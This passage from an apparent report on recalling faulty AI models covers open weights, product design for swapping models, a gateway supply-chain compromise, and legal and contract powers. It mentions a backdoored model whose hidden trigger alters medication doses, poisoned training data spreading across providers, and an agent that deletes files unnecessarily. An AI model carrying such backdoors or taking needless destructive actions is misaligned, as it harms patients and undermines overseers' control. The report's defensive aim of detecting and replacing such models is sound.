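Supporters of open weights can reply that the lack of a central off switch also protects users. When Anthropic had to shut down Fable 5, its customers had about an hour's public warning. A hospital with a downloaded model would have kept working and could have chosen when to change. Its staff would know exactly which version they had, whereas a provider can alter a hosted model without telling anyone. People still keep old versions for this kind of reason, as with Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*. Methods like Khilar's also require the weights, so customers of a hosted model can't use them.

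These advantages depend on what holders do with them, and judging by the code that Nguyen and colleagues examined, holders seem to skip most of the inspection they could do. Keeping the old model can avoid an outage, but it can also leave the holder exposed for years.

Whether that is acceptable depends largely on who gets hurt. If a faulty model harms the holder's own patients or customers, the holder has good reasons to replace it and is well placed to choose when. If it helps the holder harm other people, as an image generator that can produce abuse material does, the holder may want to keep it precisely because of the fault. In that case a central off switch is worth a great deal, and open weights don't have one. (Ending a licence is a weaker substitute, which the later discussion of contracts covers.)

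### Which descendants to replace

Recalling every descendant would waste a lot of effort on sound models, but recalling only exact copies would miss most of the faulty ones. In *When Should Model Updates Propagate?*, Struckman (2025) studied a related problem, in which a developer deletes some of a parent model's training data and retrains it. The effect on models for recognising dog breeds and aircraft depended strongly on how the deleted data related to their task, and changes in accuracy alone were a poor guide to whether the deletion mattered. Those were small image models, but the result supports sorting descendants by how the fault could have reached them.

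A workable rule asks what the child took from its parent and whether any test would reveal the fault:

| What the child took | A test would reveal the fault | No test would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The parent's weights, by copying, compression, fine-tuning or merging | Test | Replace |
| Only the parent's outputs | Test | Replace if the two share a base model or if one error could seriously hurt someone; otherwise leave and record the link |
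| Nothing that could carry the fault | Leave | Leave |

If one error could kill someone, the firm should also stop using the child model while it tests. Even if *n* independent tests find no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. If the firm checks 300 letters and finds no errors, for example, the model could still get as many as one in 100 wrong.

The letter-drafting firm has to replace DoseReader, because the model contains the weights of Alder 2.1 and no test would reveal Alder's backdoor while the trigger is unknown. If Alder's provider later discovers the trigger, the firm can add it to several hundred old notes and see whether the doses change.

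Suppose a hospital trained an IT agent on filtered records of Alder's work, using a different base model, and later learned that Alder deletes files unnecessarily. The hospital should revoke the agent's permission to delete files and test it on a few hundred tasks in which deletion is an easy but unnecessary option. It should give the agent's base model the same tasks, because that model may already have the habit, as Dang and colleagues' Qwen model did.

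A sentiment classifier was fine-tuned from a model that came in an unsafe file format, but its developer saved the new weights in a safe one. The classifier can stay in use once someone has confirmed its format. The developer's computer still needs checking, because fine-tuning meant opening the parent model's file.

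## Building products so that the model can be changed

The firm could replace DoseReader much faster if it had built its letter-drafting program with a replacement in mind. Security engineers use the term "cryptographic agility" for the ability to replace a system's cryptographic algorithms easily. They wrote rules for it largely because so many older systems lacked it, and many of those rules also apply to products built on AI models.

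### Rules for replacing an algorithm

Housley (2015), in *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms*, gives the IETF's advice to protocol designers:

1. Name the algorithm. Each connection or setting carries a label for the algorithm in use. Without one, engineers can change the algorithm only by releasing a new version of the whole protocol.
2. Let the two sides negotiate, so that they pick the best algorithm both support.
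3. Require every product to include a strong algorithm, and ideally a second one, so that a substitute is already in place when the first fails.
4. Choose a date after which products refuse the old algorithm. If the flaw is bad enough, that date may come before everyone has the new one.

The first Wi-Fi standard had a single encryption method, WEP, and its designers tied many other details of the standard to WEP. When researchers broke WEP, replacing it took a great deal of work.

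The second algorithm has to differ enough from the first that one discovery doesn't break both. Housley adds that people need to use it routinely because code that rarely runs can hide bugs, but admits that this isn't always easy.

*Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which NIST updated in June 2026, also covers the software inside an organisation. In the design it describes, programs call a shared library to encrypt data, and an administrator's policy determines which algorithms the library may use. If the policy forbids triple DES, a request to encrypt with it fails, even though the code is still there. The policy can still allow decryption, so that people can read their old files. An organisation can put a separate gateway in front of equipment that nobody can modify to do the encryption.

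These measures don't guarantee that a model can be changed quickly. Housley writes that SHA-256, the successor to SHA-1, took more than five years to go from specification to widespread use, although the specifications and code were ready fairly promptly. Vendors waited until their next release to include it, and administrators then had to change their settings. Similarly, Kim found that existing abstraction layers did not make model migrations happen any earlier.

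### Downgrade attacks

Keeping an old algorithm available has a cost even if nobody chooses it. In a downgrade attack, an attacker tricks two computers into using a weak algorithm when both support a strong one:

1. An attacker on the network intercepts the browser's list of algorithms and deletes the strong ones.
2. The server picks the best of what is left, which is weak.
3. The attacker breaks the weak encryption and reads the traffic.

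The usual defence is for both sides to compare a protected fingerprint of the whole negotiation before they trust it. But if the algorithm that protects the fingerprint is weak, the attacker can forge the fingerprint too. Barker and colleagues therefore advise developers to remove forbidden algorithms and unused options.

Fallback rules can create the same problem in an AI product. Suppose the letter-drafting firm moves to a new model but keeps the recalled one as a backup for busy periods. Anyone who can flood the new model with requests can push the hospitals' letters back to the recalled one, and ordinary heavy demand could have the same effect.

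### A design for AI products

For the letter-drafting firm, a design based on these rules would have seven parts:

1. The firm keeps the model's name in a settings file and specifies an exact version. This isn't a complete safeguard. FINOS's *Foundation Model Versioning*, guidance from a group that develops open-source software for finance, warns that a provider can change a model's hidden instructions or its hardware without telling customers.
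2. Every request goes through a gateway. The program asks for "letter drafting", and the gateway chooses the model and logs the choice.
3. Each prompt has a version number, and the firm records which model it tested the prompt with. Cesarano and Monperrus propose a single file that fixes the whole tested combination of model, prompt, filters and search index.
4. Output checks don't depend on the model's habits. A comparison of doses works with any model, whereas a filter that spots refusals by the old model's usual wording may miss the new model's.
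5. A standby model is ready. The firm sends it copies of a few real requests each week, keeps the answers away from the hospitals, and runs the full set of tests whenever a prompt or model changes.
6. The firm makes ordinary changes gradually, for example by moving 10% of letters on the first day, 50% on the second and the rest on the third.
7. The gateway blocks a recalled model, so that every request for it fails, including requests from fallback rules and restored backups. The firm also cancels the keys that give access to the model, in case a program bypasses the gateway.

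The sixth part is better suited to retiring a model than to recalling one, because its schedule would leave the old model writing 90% of the letters on the first day and half on the second, or 1.4 days' worth in all. If the model might be changing doses, the firm should move all the letters to the standby at once, or stop producing them until the standby is ready.

The block needs one exception, similar to the one for decrypting old files. Investigators may have to run the faulty model on a separate machine to reproduce its errors. Nobody else needs access, because the hospitals can read their old letters without the model.

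The firm can test the whole design by blocking its main model for an hour on a quiet morning. This would show how long the switch takes, which is the value of *R* when the standby works. It would also reveal any feature that returns blank results when its model is unavailable.

### Same interface, different behaviour

Two correct implementations of AES produce the same 128 bits when given the same key and block of text, so engineers can check a new implementation against a published list of inputs and outputs. A good library can offer two different encryption methods through the same call, so a program can switch between them with little or no change.

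AI models can also share an interface. LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, lets a program call more than 100 models in the same way. A compatible interface ensures that the new model accepts the request, but the new model's answer may be quite different from the old one's. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Assurance* that a language model has no single correct output to check against, and that the same test of the same system can give different scores on different days.

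People don't always agree on what is correct either. Casey and colleagues describe how three Verint developers marked a model's answer to a question about UK benefits. Someone had asked whether a limit on benefits applied to them, since their husband was a pensioner. The model's answer was no, although according to the source text the limit might apply if one partner was under pension age. One developer marked the answer correct, another marked it incorrect, and the third marked it irrelevant.

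The firm therefore has to check whether the new model does the job well enough, and passing general benchmarks doesn't prove that it does. OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that such failures are usually silent, because an AI product whose parts don't match keeps giving plausible answers, where ordinary software would tend to crash. In their hypothetical example, a product's search index, filter and instructions all change within the same two weeks, after which its answers get worse and nobody can tell why. Measurements from real products seem to be scarce, and Verint's are the most useful here.

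### How Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku

Verint's service answers questions for call-centre staff, using documents supplied with each question. It has to reply in XML, a structured text format, and say when it can't answer. According to Casey and colleagues, the company's products lose a model about once every 12 months. When Claude 3 Haiku approached its end of life, Verint first ruled out models that failed its checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost or regional hosting, which left eleven models.

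| Candidate | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | Could not produce the XML reliably |
| Nova Micro | About 9 points less correct than the old model on Verint's own questions |
| Nova Lite and Gemma 3 27B | Not clearly better than the old model |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Too slow, with a typical answer taking 1.7 to 1.9 seconds, up from 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Most correct, but available in only one of four regions outside the US |
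| Nova Pro and Qwen3-235B | Good, but missing from two or three of those regions |
| Qwen3-32B | Chosen as the main replacement |
| Nova 2 Lite | Chosen for requests that include files |

A firm that had named Claude 4.5 Haiku, the old model's obvious successor, as its standby without checking would have had no model to run in three of those regions. Even a small setting could affect output. When Verint turned on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode, the share of badly styled answers to Verint's own questions rose from 2.1% to 7.5%.

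Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, did most of the marking, and Verint measured how often it agreed with people. On the company's own questions, the best marking method accepted a share *a* = 90.5% of correct answers, but also a share *b* = 37.5% of wrong ones. If right and wrong answers are equally likely to begin with, the chance that an accepted answer is really correct is

*a* / (*a* + *b*) ≈ 71%,

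and the chance that a rejected answer is correct is

(1 − *a*) / (2 − *a* − *b*) ≈ 13%.

Verint averaged these chances for each model, accounting for uncertainty in *a* and *b*. Qwen3-32B scored 9.8 percentage points higher on correctness than Claude 3 Haiku on the company's own questions, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 16.2.

This is much better than trusting the automatic marks, but the assumption of equal odds pulls every model's score towards the middle. At these rates, a real difference of 10 points would appear as about three points. This mattered little here because the chosen models came out ahead. A firm checking whether a standby model is safe should be more careful, because the method would also make a real loss of quality look small.

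The old prompt transferred well. Verint tried to adapt it to Nova 2 Lite by hand, with Amazon's prompt optimiser, and with another automatic method, but none of the new versions was clearly better. The version from Amazon's optimiser lowered correctness on a set of public questions by about 3 points. Another version made fewer mistakes on Verint's own questions but declined to answer 7.5% of them, up from 2.1%.

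That would help in a recall, because a firm could start with the prompt it already has. But Verint's task is fairly narrow, its tests were only in English, and Qwen3-32B needed examples of correct XML in its prompt before its results were competitive. A prompt that depends more on one model's judgement or tone might not transfer as well.

Verint's marker came from the same provider as the model it was replacing. That is acceptable in an ordinary retirement, but if a recall had covered all of Anthropic's models, Verint would have lost its marker as well as its product. The coding assistant that programmers use for the migration may also run on the recalled model. They would then have to work without it or let a possibly compromised model write the code for its own replacement. A firm can prepare by keeping test questions with human-checked answers and a second coding assistant from another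 provider.

### When the standby fails too

A backup model from the same provider helps only if the problem is confined to one model. Opus 4.8 could replace Fable 5 in June, but it would not have helped the Pentagon, which had to give up all of Anthropic's models.

Using two providers doesn't guarantee two independent models. A firm that used Cursor's Composer 2 and kept Kimi K2.5 in reserve would have had two descendants of the same base model. The parent field in the firm's inventory would show this if Cursor had disclosed which base model it used.

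Two models that were not built from the same earlier model may still have learned from the same data. Developers collect much of the same public text and often train on other models' answers, so one set of poisoned documents could reach several companies. It is hard to estimate how often this would give two models the same fault. Testing both for the same known failures would help find shared faults, but not a hidden backdoor.

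The standby may also be sound but too busy. Suppose the recalled model handles a share *m* of all requests in the market, and the remaining providers can each increase their traffic by a fraction *s*. If everyone switches at once, the share of displaced requests that they can serve is at most

*s*(1 − *m*) / *m*.

With *m* = 10% and *s* = 20%, there is room for all the displaced requests, but if *m* rises to 40%, only 30% of them get through. Although these numbers are invented, capacity limits already cause most failed requests in Datadog's records, even without a recall. A rehearsal by one firm when demand is low would not reveal this shortage. The firm could reserve capacity, or it could run a downloaded model on its own servers if it had enough hardware for its normal traffic.

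### The gateway as a new weak point

A gateway makes switching models easier, but every request then depends on it. If each model works 99% of the time, a product with one model is down for about 88 hours a year. With a standby model and a gateway that works 99.9% of the time, downtime falls to about 10 hours, around nine of them caused by the gateway. This assumes that failures are independent.

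It also stores the access keys for every model, which makes it attractive to thieves. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main site for sharing Python software. These versions searched any computer that ran them for passwords and access keys, and sent what they found to the attackers. LiteLLM's developers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a tool the developers used to scan their own software for security problems (*Security Update*, 2026).

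PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the two hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked the files. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is probably more accurate because PyPI runs the site and gives a detailed timeline. There were fewer affected organisations than downloads, because automated systems often install the same package repeatedly. Even so, Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

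PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image were safe because it specified the exact version of each component. That was no longer enough on 21 October, when LiteLLM's own release system published a compromised version both on PyPI and as a container image, as Wang (2026) reports in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. The attack began with a master key that had been in a public code repository since May. EconoTimes' *SlowMist Warns LiteLLM 1.107.0 May Expose Cloud and AI Credentials* (2026) adds that the image carried the labels "latest" and "main-stable", so a server set to fetch either one could have installed it automatically.

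Some owners leave their gateways unsecured. Shriki (2026) found in *Off Guard* that nearly one in ten of about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet accepted a default master key or required no login.

If someone stole the letter-drafting firm's keys during a recall, the firm might have to shut down the gateway and lose its standby. Every patient's notes also pass through the gateway, and an intruder who controlled it could unblock the recalled model.

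PyPI recommends using a lock file and a cooldown. The lock file records the exact version and hash of each package, so the firm can't install an altered file by accident. The cooldown makes the installer ignore anything published in, say, the past three days, which would have been long enough to avoid the March release. It needs an exception for urgent security fixes, or it will delay repairs to known flaws. The firm should also store a separate key for its standby model outside the gateway and be able to call that model directly.

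A firm with one product and two models may be safer with a settings file and a short piece of its own code than with a general-purpose gateway. An organisation with hundreds of products has more reason to accept the risk of a gateway, since it would otherwise have to block a recalled model in each product separately.

### Whether a standby is worth its cost

Let *K* be the yearly cost of keeping a standby ready, *p* the chance of a sudden recall in a given year, *c* the chance that the standby fails too, and *L* the loss that a working standby would prevent. On money alone, it is worth having if

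*K* < *p*(1 − *c*)*L*.

Suppose the letter-drafting firm spends $10,000 a year on a standby, for two weeks of testing and a small bill from a second provider. Suppose also that a recall without the standby would cause a three-week outage and cost $60,000 in refunds and lost customers, and that the standby has a one in four chance of failing as well. The standby then pays for itself only if *p* is above 22%, or about one sudden recall every four and a half years, which is more often than most firms would expect.

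But the firm will have to test a new model anyway when its current one retires, which at Verint happens about once a year. If most of the standby's testing counts towards that replacement, the extra cost of keeping a standby ready might be only $2,000, and the break-even chance falls to about 4%. A small firm can reduce the cost further by rehearsing once a quarter and sending the standby no traffic in between. All these figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on *L*, which the firm can estimate from its own contracts.

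A hospital, unlike the firm that sold it the program, can't add a second model. It can ask the firm when it last rehearsed a switch and how long that took. During an outage, the hospital's doctors can type discharge letters themselves. If it sends out 100 letters a day and each takes 15 minutes longer without the program, an outage adds 25 hours of doctors' work a day. That is expensive but bearable for a week, provided that new staff know how to write the letters themselves.

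When an outage could kill someone, the choice of fallback should depend on how long the customer can manage without the product, rather than on money. A hospital that uses a product to route ambulances should set that limit in minutes and require a fallback that takes over within it. Housley notes that devices in health and safety systems often need certification before anyone can use them, so an uncertified standby might be useless in an emergency. The last fallback should probably not use a language model, because another model might share an ancestor with the recalled one. It could be a dispatcher with a map and a radio.

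## Legal powers and contract terms

A firm with a tested standby can switch quickly, but only after somebody tells it its model is faulty. That warning may come from a government, or from a supplier under a contract. Governments can order some providers to stop running a hosted model, though the legal basis is disputed in the US and untested in the EU. They have much less power over downloaded weights, and no law ensures that a notice reaches every firm in the supply chain. Contracts could make up for much of this, but standard contracts generally don't.

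### What the EU can order

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that firms build on them. National authorities do most of the enforcement on systems, while the European Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explains.

*Article 93*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out the Commission's main power over models. The Commission may ask a provider to meet its legal duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It has had this power since 2 August 2026. If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

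The evidence required depends on the measure. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk in the EU. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows independent experts to carry out that evaluation, with access to the model through its API or source code. For a recall, Article 93 requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". It sets no emergency timetable, and the Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. It is also unclear what recalling a model would involve, because the Act defines recall only for AI systems.

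Article 93 applies to providers, including those that give models away. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* quotes the Act's definition of supplying a model, which covers commercial activity "whether in return for payment or free of charge". The Commission could therefore tell a company to take down a download page, but it could not use Article 93 against people who already had the files. A firm that fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if it changes the model substantially. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold for fine-tuning at about a third of the computing used to train the original model, which few firms would reach.

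The Act's rules on high-risk systems would bind product makers more directly. Under Article 20, a firm that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell its distributors and deployers. A national authority can order the same steps under Article 79, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. But the 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Until then, the letter-drafting firm would have a legal duty to recall its program mainly if the program fell under the separate law on medical devices.

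### The export-control letter

The US Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June with a letter to one company. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the letter as an "is informed" notice, which lets the department tell a company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something, without first holding a hearing or publishing its evidence. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but it covered foreign nationals from every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models served.

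The main legal doubt is whether answering a prompt counts as an export. Under US export rules, giving a foreign national in the US access to controlled "technology" or source code can count as an export if it amounts to a release. Someone who sends a prompt to Fable 5 never sees its weights or code, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But the rules don't treat sharing a finished program with a foreign national in the US as an export, even though engineers can work backwards from the program to its source code.

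Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and a week later Commerce told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

Export law fits weights better, because handing over the file probably releases the technology, but the rules exempt software that has already spread widely, which probably includes any weights that anyone can download. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that such controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House's voluntary framework for advanced models also leaves out open models.

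The letter bound Anthropic, but its customers also had work to do. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised them to look for the models behind aliases, fallback rules and internal tools. It also suggested recording when access stopped and which model they used instead.

### Supply-chain designations and the courts

The Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) of 2018 covers government technology purchases more widely.

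Both laws require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. FASCSA normally gives the supplier 30 days to respond, according to the statute's text on PocketLaw. If national security is urgently at stake, the agency can decide first and delay the notice, according to the text on LegalFix.

In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the Pentagon had misused Section 3252. Judge Rita Lin found that the law concerns covert acts, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. The record did not show which less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered. The government also conceded that no statute supported Defense Secretary Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

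In September a divided appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the FASCSA designation. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without meaning any harm. The court's concern was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by the technology trade association CCIA. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law to address deliberate, deceptive sabotage.

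Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws. Only the D.C. Circuit hears challenges to FASCSA designations, so its reading applies nationwide. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

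Neither law is well suited to a model that is misaligned by accident. Section 3252 requires an adversary. FASCSA, as the D.C. Circuit reads it, doesn't require bad intent, but somebody still has to "manipulate" the product, and it isn't obvious who does so when training goes wrong. An agency that only wants to stop using a faulty model needs neither law, because Judge Lin left agencies free to end their contracts lawfully.

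FASCSA also allows exclusion and removal orders, which come closer to a recall that applies throughout a supply chain. Mayer Brown's *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes the contract clause that implements them. A contractor must check a government website for new orders at least every three months and make a "reasonable inquiry" into its own supply chain. It has three business days to report any use of the banned product and ten to report how it plans to address that use. Subcontractors at every level have the same duties.

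Three business days is a short deadline, but it might not start running for three months if a contractor checks the website only once a quarter. The clause covers only federal work, and agencies can grant waivers. As of spring 2026, the government had issued no such order against Anthropic, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

The US Federal Trade Commission can require a company to delete a model, but the process is slower. After an investigation, it reached a settlement in 2021 that required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models trained on users' photos and confirm the deletion in writing. The deletion was a penalty for misusing data. To get a similar order against a faulty model, the agency would probably need to show unfair or deceptive conduct.

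The table compares the powers that governments have over each company in the chain.

| Power | Model provider | Reseller | Product maker | Holder of downloaded weights | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 93 | Yes | No | Only if it substantially changes the model | No | Recall must be "necessary and appropriate" |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Only if it also supplies the system | As a distributor of the system | Yes | Only if it supplies or uses such a system | Reason to think the system breaks the rules |
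| US export-control letter | Yes | If Commerce notifies it too | If Commerce notifies it too | Probably not, if anyone can download them | None in public |
| US supply-chain designation | Loses covered federal sales | For covered federal work | For covered federal work | For covered federal work | Written finding of risk and necessity |

### Fast powers and fair process

Emergency powers are useful because a faulty model keeps running during a hearing. If a hosted model answers 24 million requests a day, each day of delay adds 24 million answers that somebody may have to check. Advance notice can also give an attacker who knows a backdoor's trigger time to use it before the shutdown. Courts may well be sympathetic to the use of these powers. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against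 the military's need to manage its AI during a war.

Critics of the June letter objected mainly to how the government had reached its decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal tests or agreed thresholds for danger. According to CEPA, a policy institute, the US and UK had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Tech Policy Press points out that when officials decide in private on disputed facts, outsiders can't tell which legal theory they are applying.

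Fixing this may require a new statute. An executive order in June set up the voluntary framework, but Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without authority from Congress. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished in October.

Much of this disagreement goes away if the process can follow the shutdown. FASCSA's urgent procedure already works this way, and Judge Lin accepted that a real emergency can justify acting before the supplier is heard. A recall law could let a named official stop a hosted model for 72 hours if the official gives the company written evidence of the fault. Only a court could extend the order. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to defend its June letter by the following Monday evening, but the restriction actually lasted 18 days. The law should also allow milder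 measures, such as disabling one feature. Rasser makes the general case for such options in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

A 72-hour limit would suit a suspected jailbreak better than a suspected backdoor, which could take weeks to confirm. For a backdoor, a court would have to extend the order on incomplete evidence or allow the model back into use.

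### What providers' terms allow

Standard terms make it easy for a provider to stop supplying a model, and they leave customers with most of the cost. Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 let the company suspend service if there was a risk to the service or the law forbade supply. The company promised reasonable efforts to give notice but accepted no liability for losses caused by the suspension. Those terms and OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement limited most liability to roughly what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months.

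Amazon's customer agreement has required AWS to give 12 months' notice before dropping an important function, with exceptions for security problems and legal requirements. This doesn't guarantee that a particular model will stay available for a year, since the notice periods for models on Bedrock are shorter. Large customers can negotiate better terms.

Suppose the letter-drafting firm pays its provider $2,000 a month. The cap would be $24,000, but the three-week outage in the earlier example cost the firm $60,000 in refunds and lost customers. The firm may not recover even that much, since such terms usually exclude lost profits and the provider may owe nothing for a suspension.

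A provider that reserves the right to improve its service can replace the model behind a general model name without asking anyone. This helps if the change removes a fault, but the contract should require the provider to report the date of the change.

These terms give a provider the right to stop a model, but they generally don't require the provider to stop one that turns out to be faulty, or require its customers to warn their own customers.

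### Ending a licence for open weights

Publishers of open weights can attach conditions to their use, but few have kept the right to recall a sound licence-holder's copy. The licences of three models mentioned earlier or closely related to them show the range:

- **WizardLM-2 8x22B.** Microsoft released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, whose copyright permission is irrevocable for anyone who keeps to the terms. Deleting the download page therefore did not end anyone's right to use a copy.
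- **Llama 3.1.** Meta can end the licence of a user who breaks its terms, and that user must then delete the model. A fault in the model is not a breach by the user.
- **Stable Diffusion 1.5.** Its licence asks users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version". That would help if the publisher released a repaired model, but Runway simply removed the old one.

A publisher could write a stronger clause that ends permission to use the model once the publisher announces a serious fault. To enforce it, the publisher would first have to find the people who hold copies, which is hard because it can't see where downloaded weights are running. It would then need a legal claim against each of them, and somebody who got the file from a re-upload may never have agreed to the licence. The publisher might sue for copyright infringement instead, but courts may not protect weights, since a training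 process produced them, not a person.

Such a clause would probably work best against companies that host models or sell products built on them, because they are easy to find and their lawyers would not want to defend the use of a recalled model. It would do little about copies on hobbyists' laptops and would not stop criminals. It would also put off careful buyers, who might fear that the publisher would use the clause to force them onto a paid version.

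The First Amendment could also limit a US government order to delete copies of a model. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech. If they do, the government would need much stronger grounds for restricting them.

Llama's licence also requires anyone who distributes a model built from Llama to put "Llama" at the start of its name. In a recall, this rule may be more useful than the licence's termination clause. If Kimi's licence had contained the same rule and Cursor had followed it, Composer 2's customers could have found the base model with a simple search.

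### Banks' supplier registers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires some of the preparation a recall would need. It has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts for digital services, including the subcontractors that matter to its critical functions. For those functions, the firm must have a tested plan for leaving each supplier. The contract must give the firm the right to terminate and a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service.

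Supervisors collect the registers, so they can see when many banks depend on the same company. In November 2025 they used the registers to name 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a model on one of those clouds were faulty, a supervisor would at least know which banks to contact first.

The registers list companies and services, so a search might find the cloud company without showing which model or version a bank uses. A bank that downloaded free weights and runs them itself may have no service contract to list. An exit plan may also assume that the old supplier will keep working until the bank is ready to leave. That suits a bankruptcy or a price rise, but in a recall the bank can't keep using the old model while it prepares to leave.

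US federal contracts cover fewer of these points. White House guidance from April 2025 tells agencies to avoid depending on one AI supplier, for example by making sure they can move their data elsewhere. An executive order from July 2025 requires terms that charge the vendor for removing a language model, but only if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke the order's rules on political neutrality. That condition is much too narrow for a recall of a compromised or misaligned model.

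In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. This language covers how the department may use a model and would not help it remove one. When the Pentagon needed Anthropic's help with the transition in February, President Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not cooperate, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already offered several times to help. A transition clause in the contract would have settled the matter in advance.

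### Clauses that would speed a recall

A contract designed for recalls would have eight clauses. The times in the table are examples, and a product that sets doses should have shorter times than one that writes advertisements.

| Clause | What it would require | Delay it would reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The supplier names the model, its version and its parent model, and reports changes | Finding the affected products |
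| Notice down the chain | Each company passes a recall notice to its customers within four hours | Waiting for each supplier to decide whom to tell |
| Deadline | Each company stops using the model within 24 hours | Putting the work off |
| Right to suspend | Either side can stop the model at once without breaking the contract | Legal argument before the shutdown |
| Help with transition | The supplier provides logs, prompts, test results and staff time | Adapting and testing a replacement |
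| Standby capacity | A second supplier reserves enough capacity for normal traffic | Queuing when everyone switches at once |
| Proof of removal | The company provides request logs and a signed statement covering backups and fallbacks | Finding leftover uses months later |
| Allocation of cost | The contract fixes who pays for switching and for checking old work | Arguing about money before starting |

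The clause on who pays for a recall needs the most care, because a provider that bears the full cost may hesitate to announce a fault, and customers that bear it may hesitate to act on the announcement. One compromise is to lower the cap on the provider's liability if it reports a fault within a day of confirming it, and to remove the cap if it hides one.

A customer's right to stop using a recalled model can be useless if nobody has to tell it about the recall. Suppose Northbank AI licenses a model to a software company called Reedmere, which runs the model on its own servers as part of a text service it sells to the letter-drafting firm. Reedmere's contract with Northbank gives it seven days to stop using a recalled model. The firm can suspend Reedmere's service at any time and has a standby that can take over in an hour, but it may not know it needs to act, because neither of Reedmere's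 contracts requires Reedmere to pass on a recall notice.

1. At nine o'clock on Monday morning, Northbank tells Reedmere that the model sometimes changes doses.
2. Reedmere's managers decide to say nothing until they have a replacement, because they worry about losing customers.
3. The firm hears nothing, so it doesn't use its standby or its right to suspend.
4. The following Monday, Reedmere switches to a new model. The text service never stops, so nobody at the firm notices.

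If each of the forty hospitals produces 100 letters a day, the faulty model has written 28,000 letters since Northbank's warning. With a four-hour notice clause, the firm would have heard by one o'clock on the first day and switched models by two. At an even rate day and night, the faulty model would have written about 830 letters in those five hours. The hospitals would also have learned that they needed to check the older letters, which they never find out without the clause.

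A small firm can't rewrite a large provider's standard terms, so the first companies to get these clauses will probably be banks, governments and hospital groups. Regulation can help smaller buyers. DORA requires every financial firm to get similar terms, so a supplier that wants to sell to banks has a reason to put them in its standard contract.

### Promises of stable service

Many contracts give suppliers a financial reason to keep a faulty model running. Suppose the letter-drafting firm has promised the hospitals that its program will be available 99.9% of the time, which allows less than nine hours of outage a year. If the firm shuts down a faulty model at once and needs four days to replace it, it breaks that promise and owes refunds. It can avoid this by leaving the model running, at least until someone traces a wrong dose to the model.

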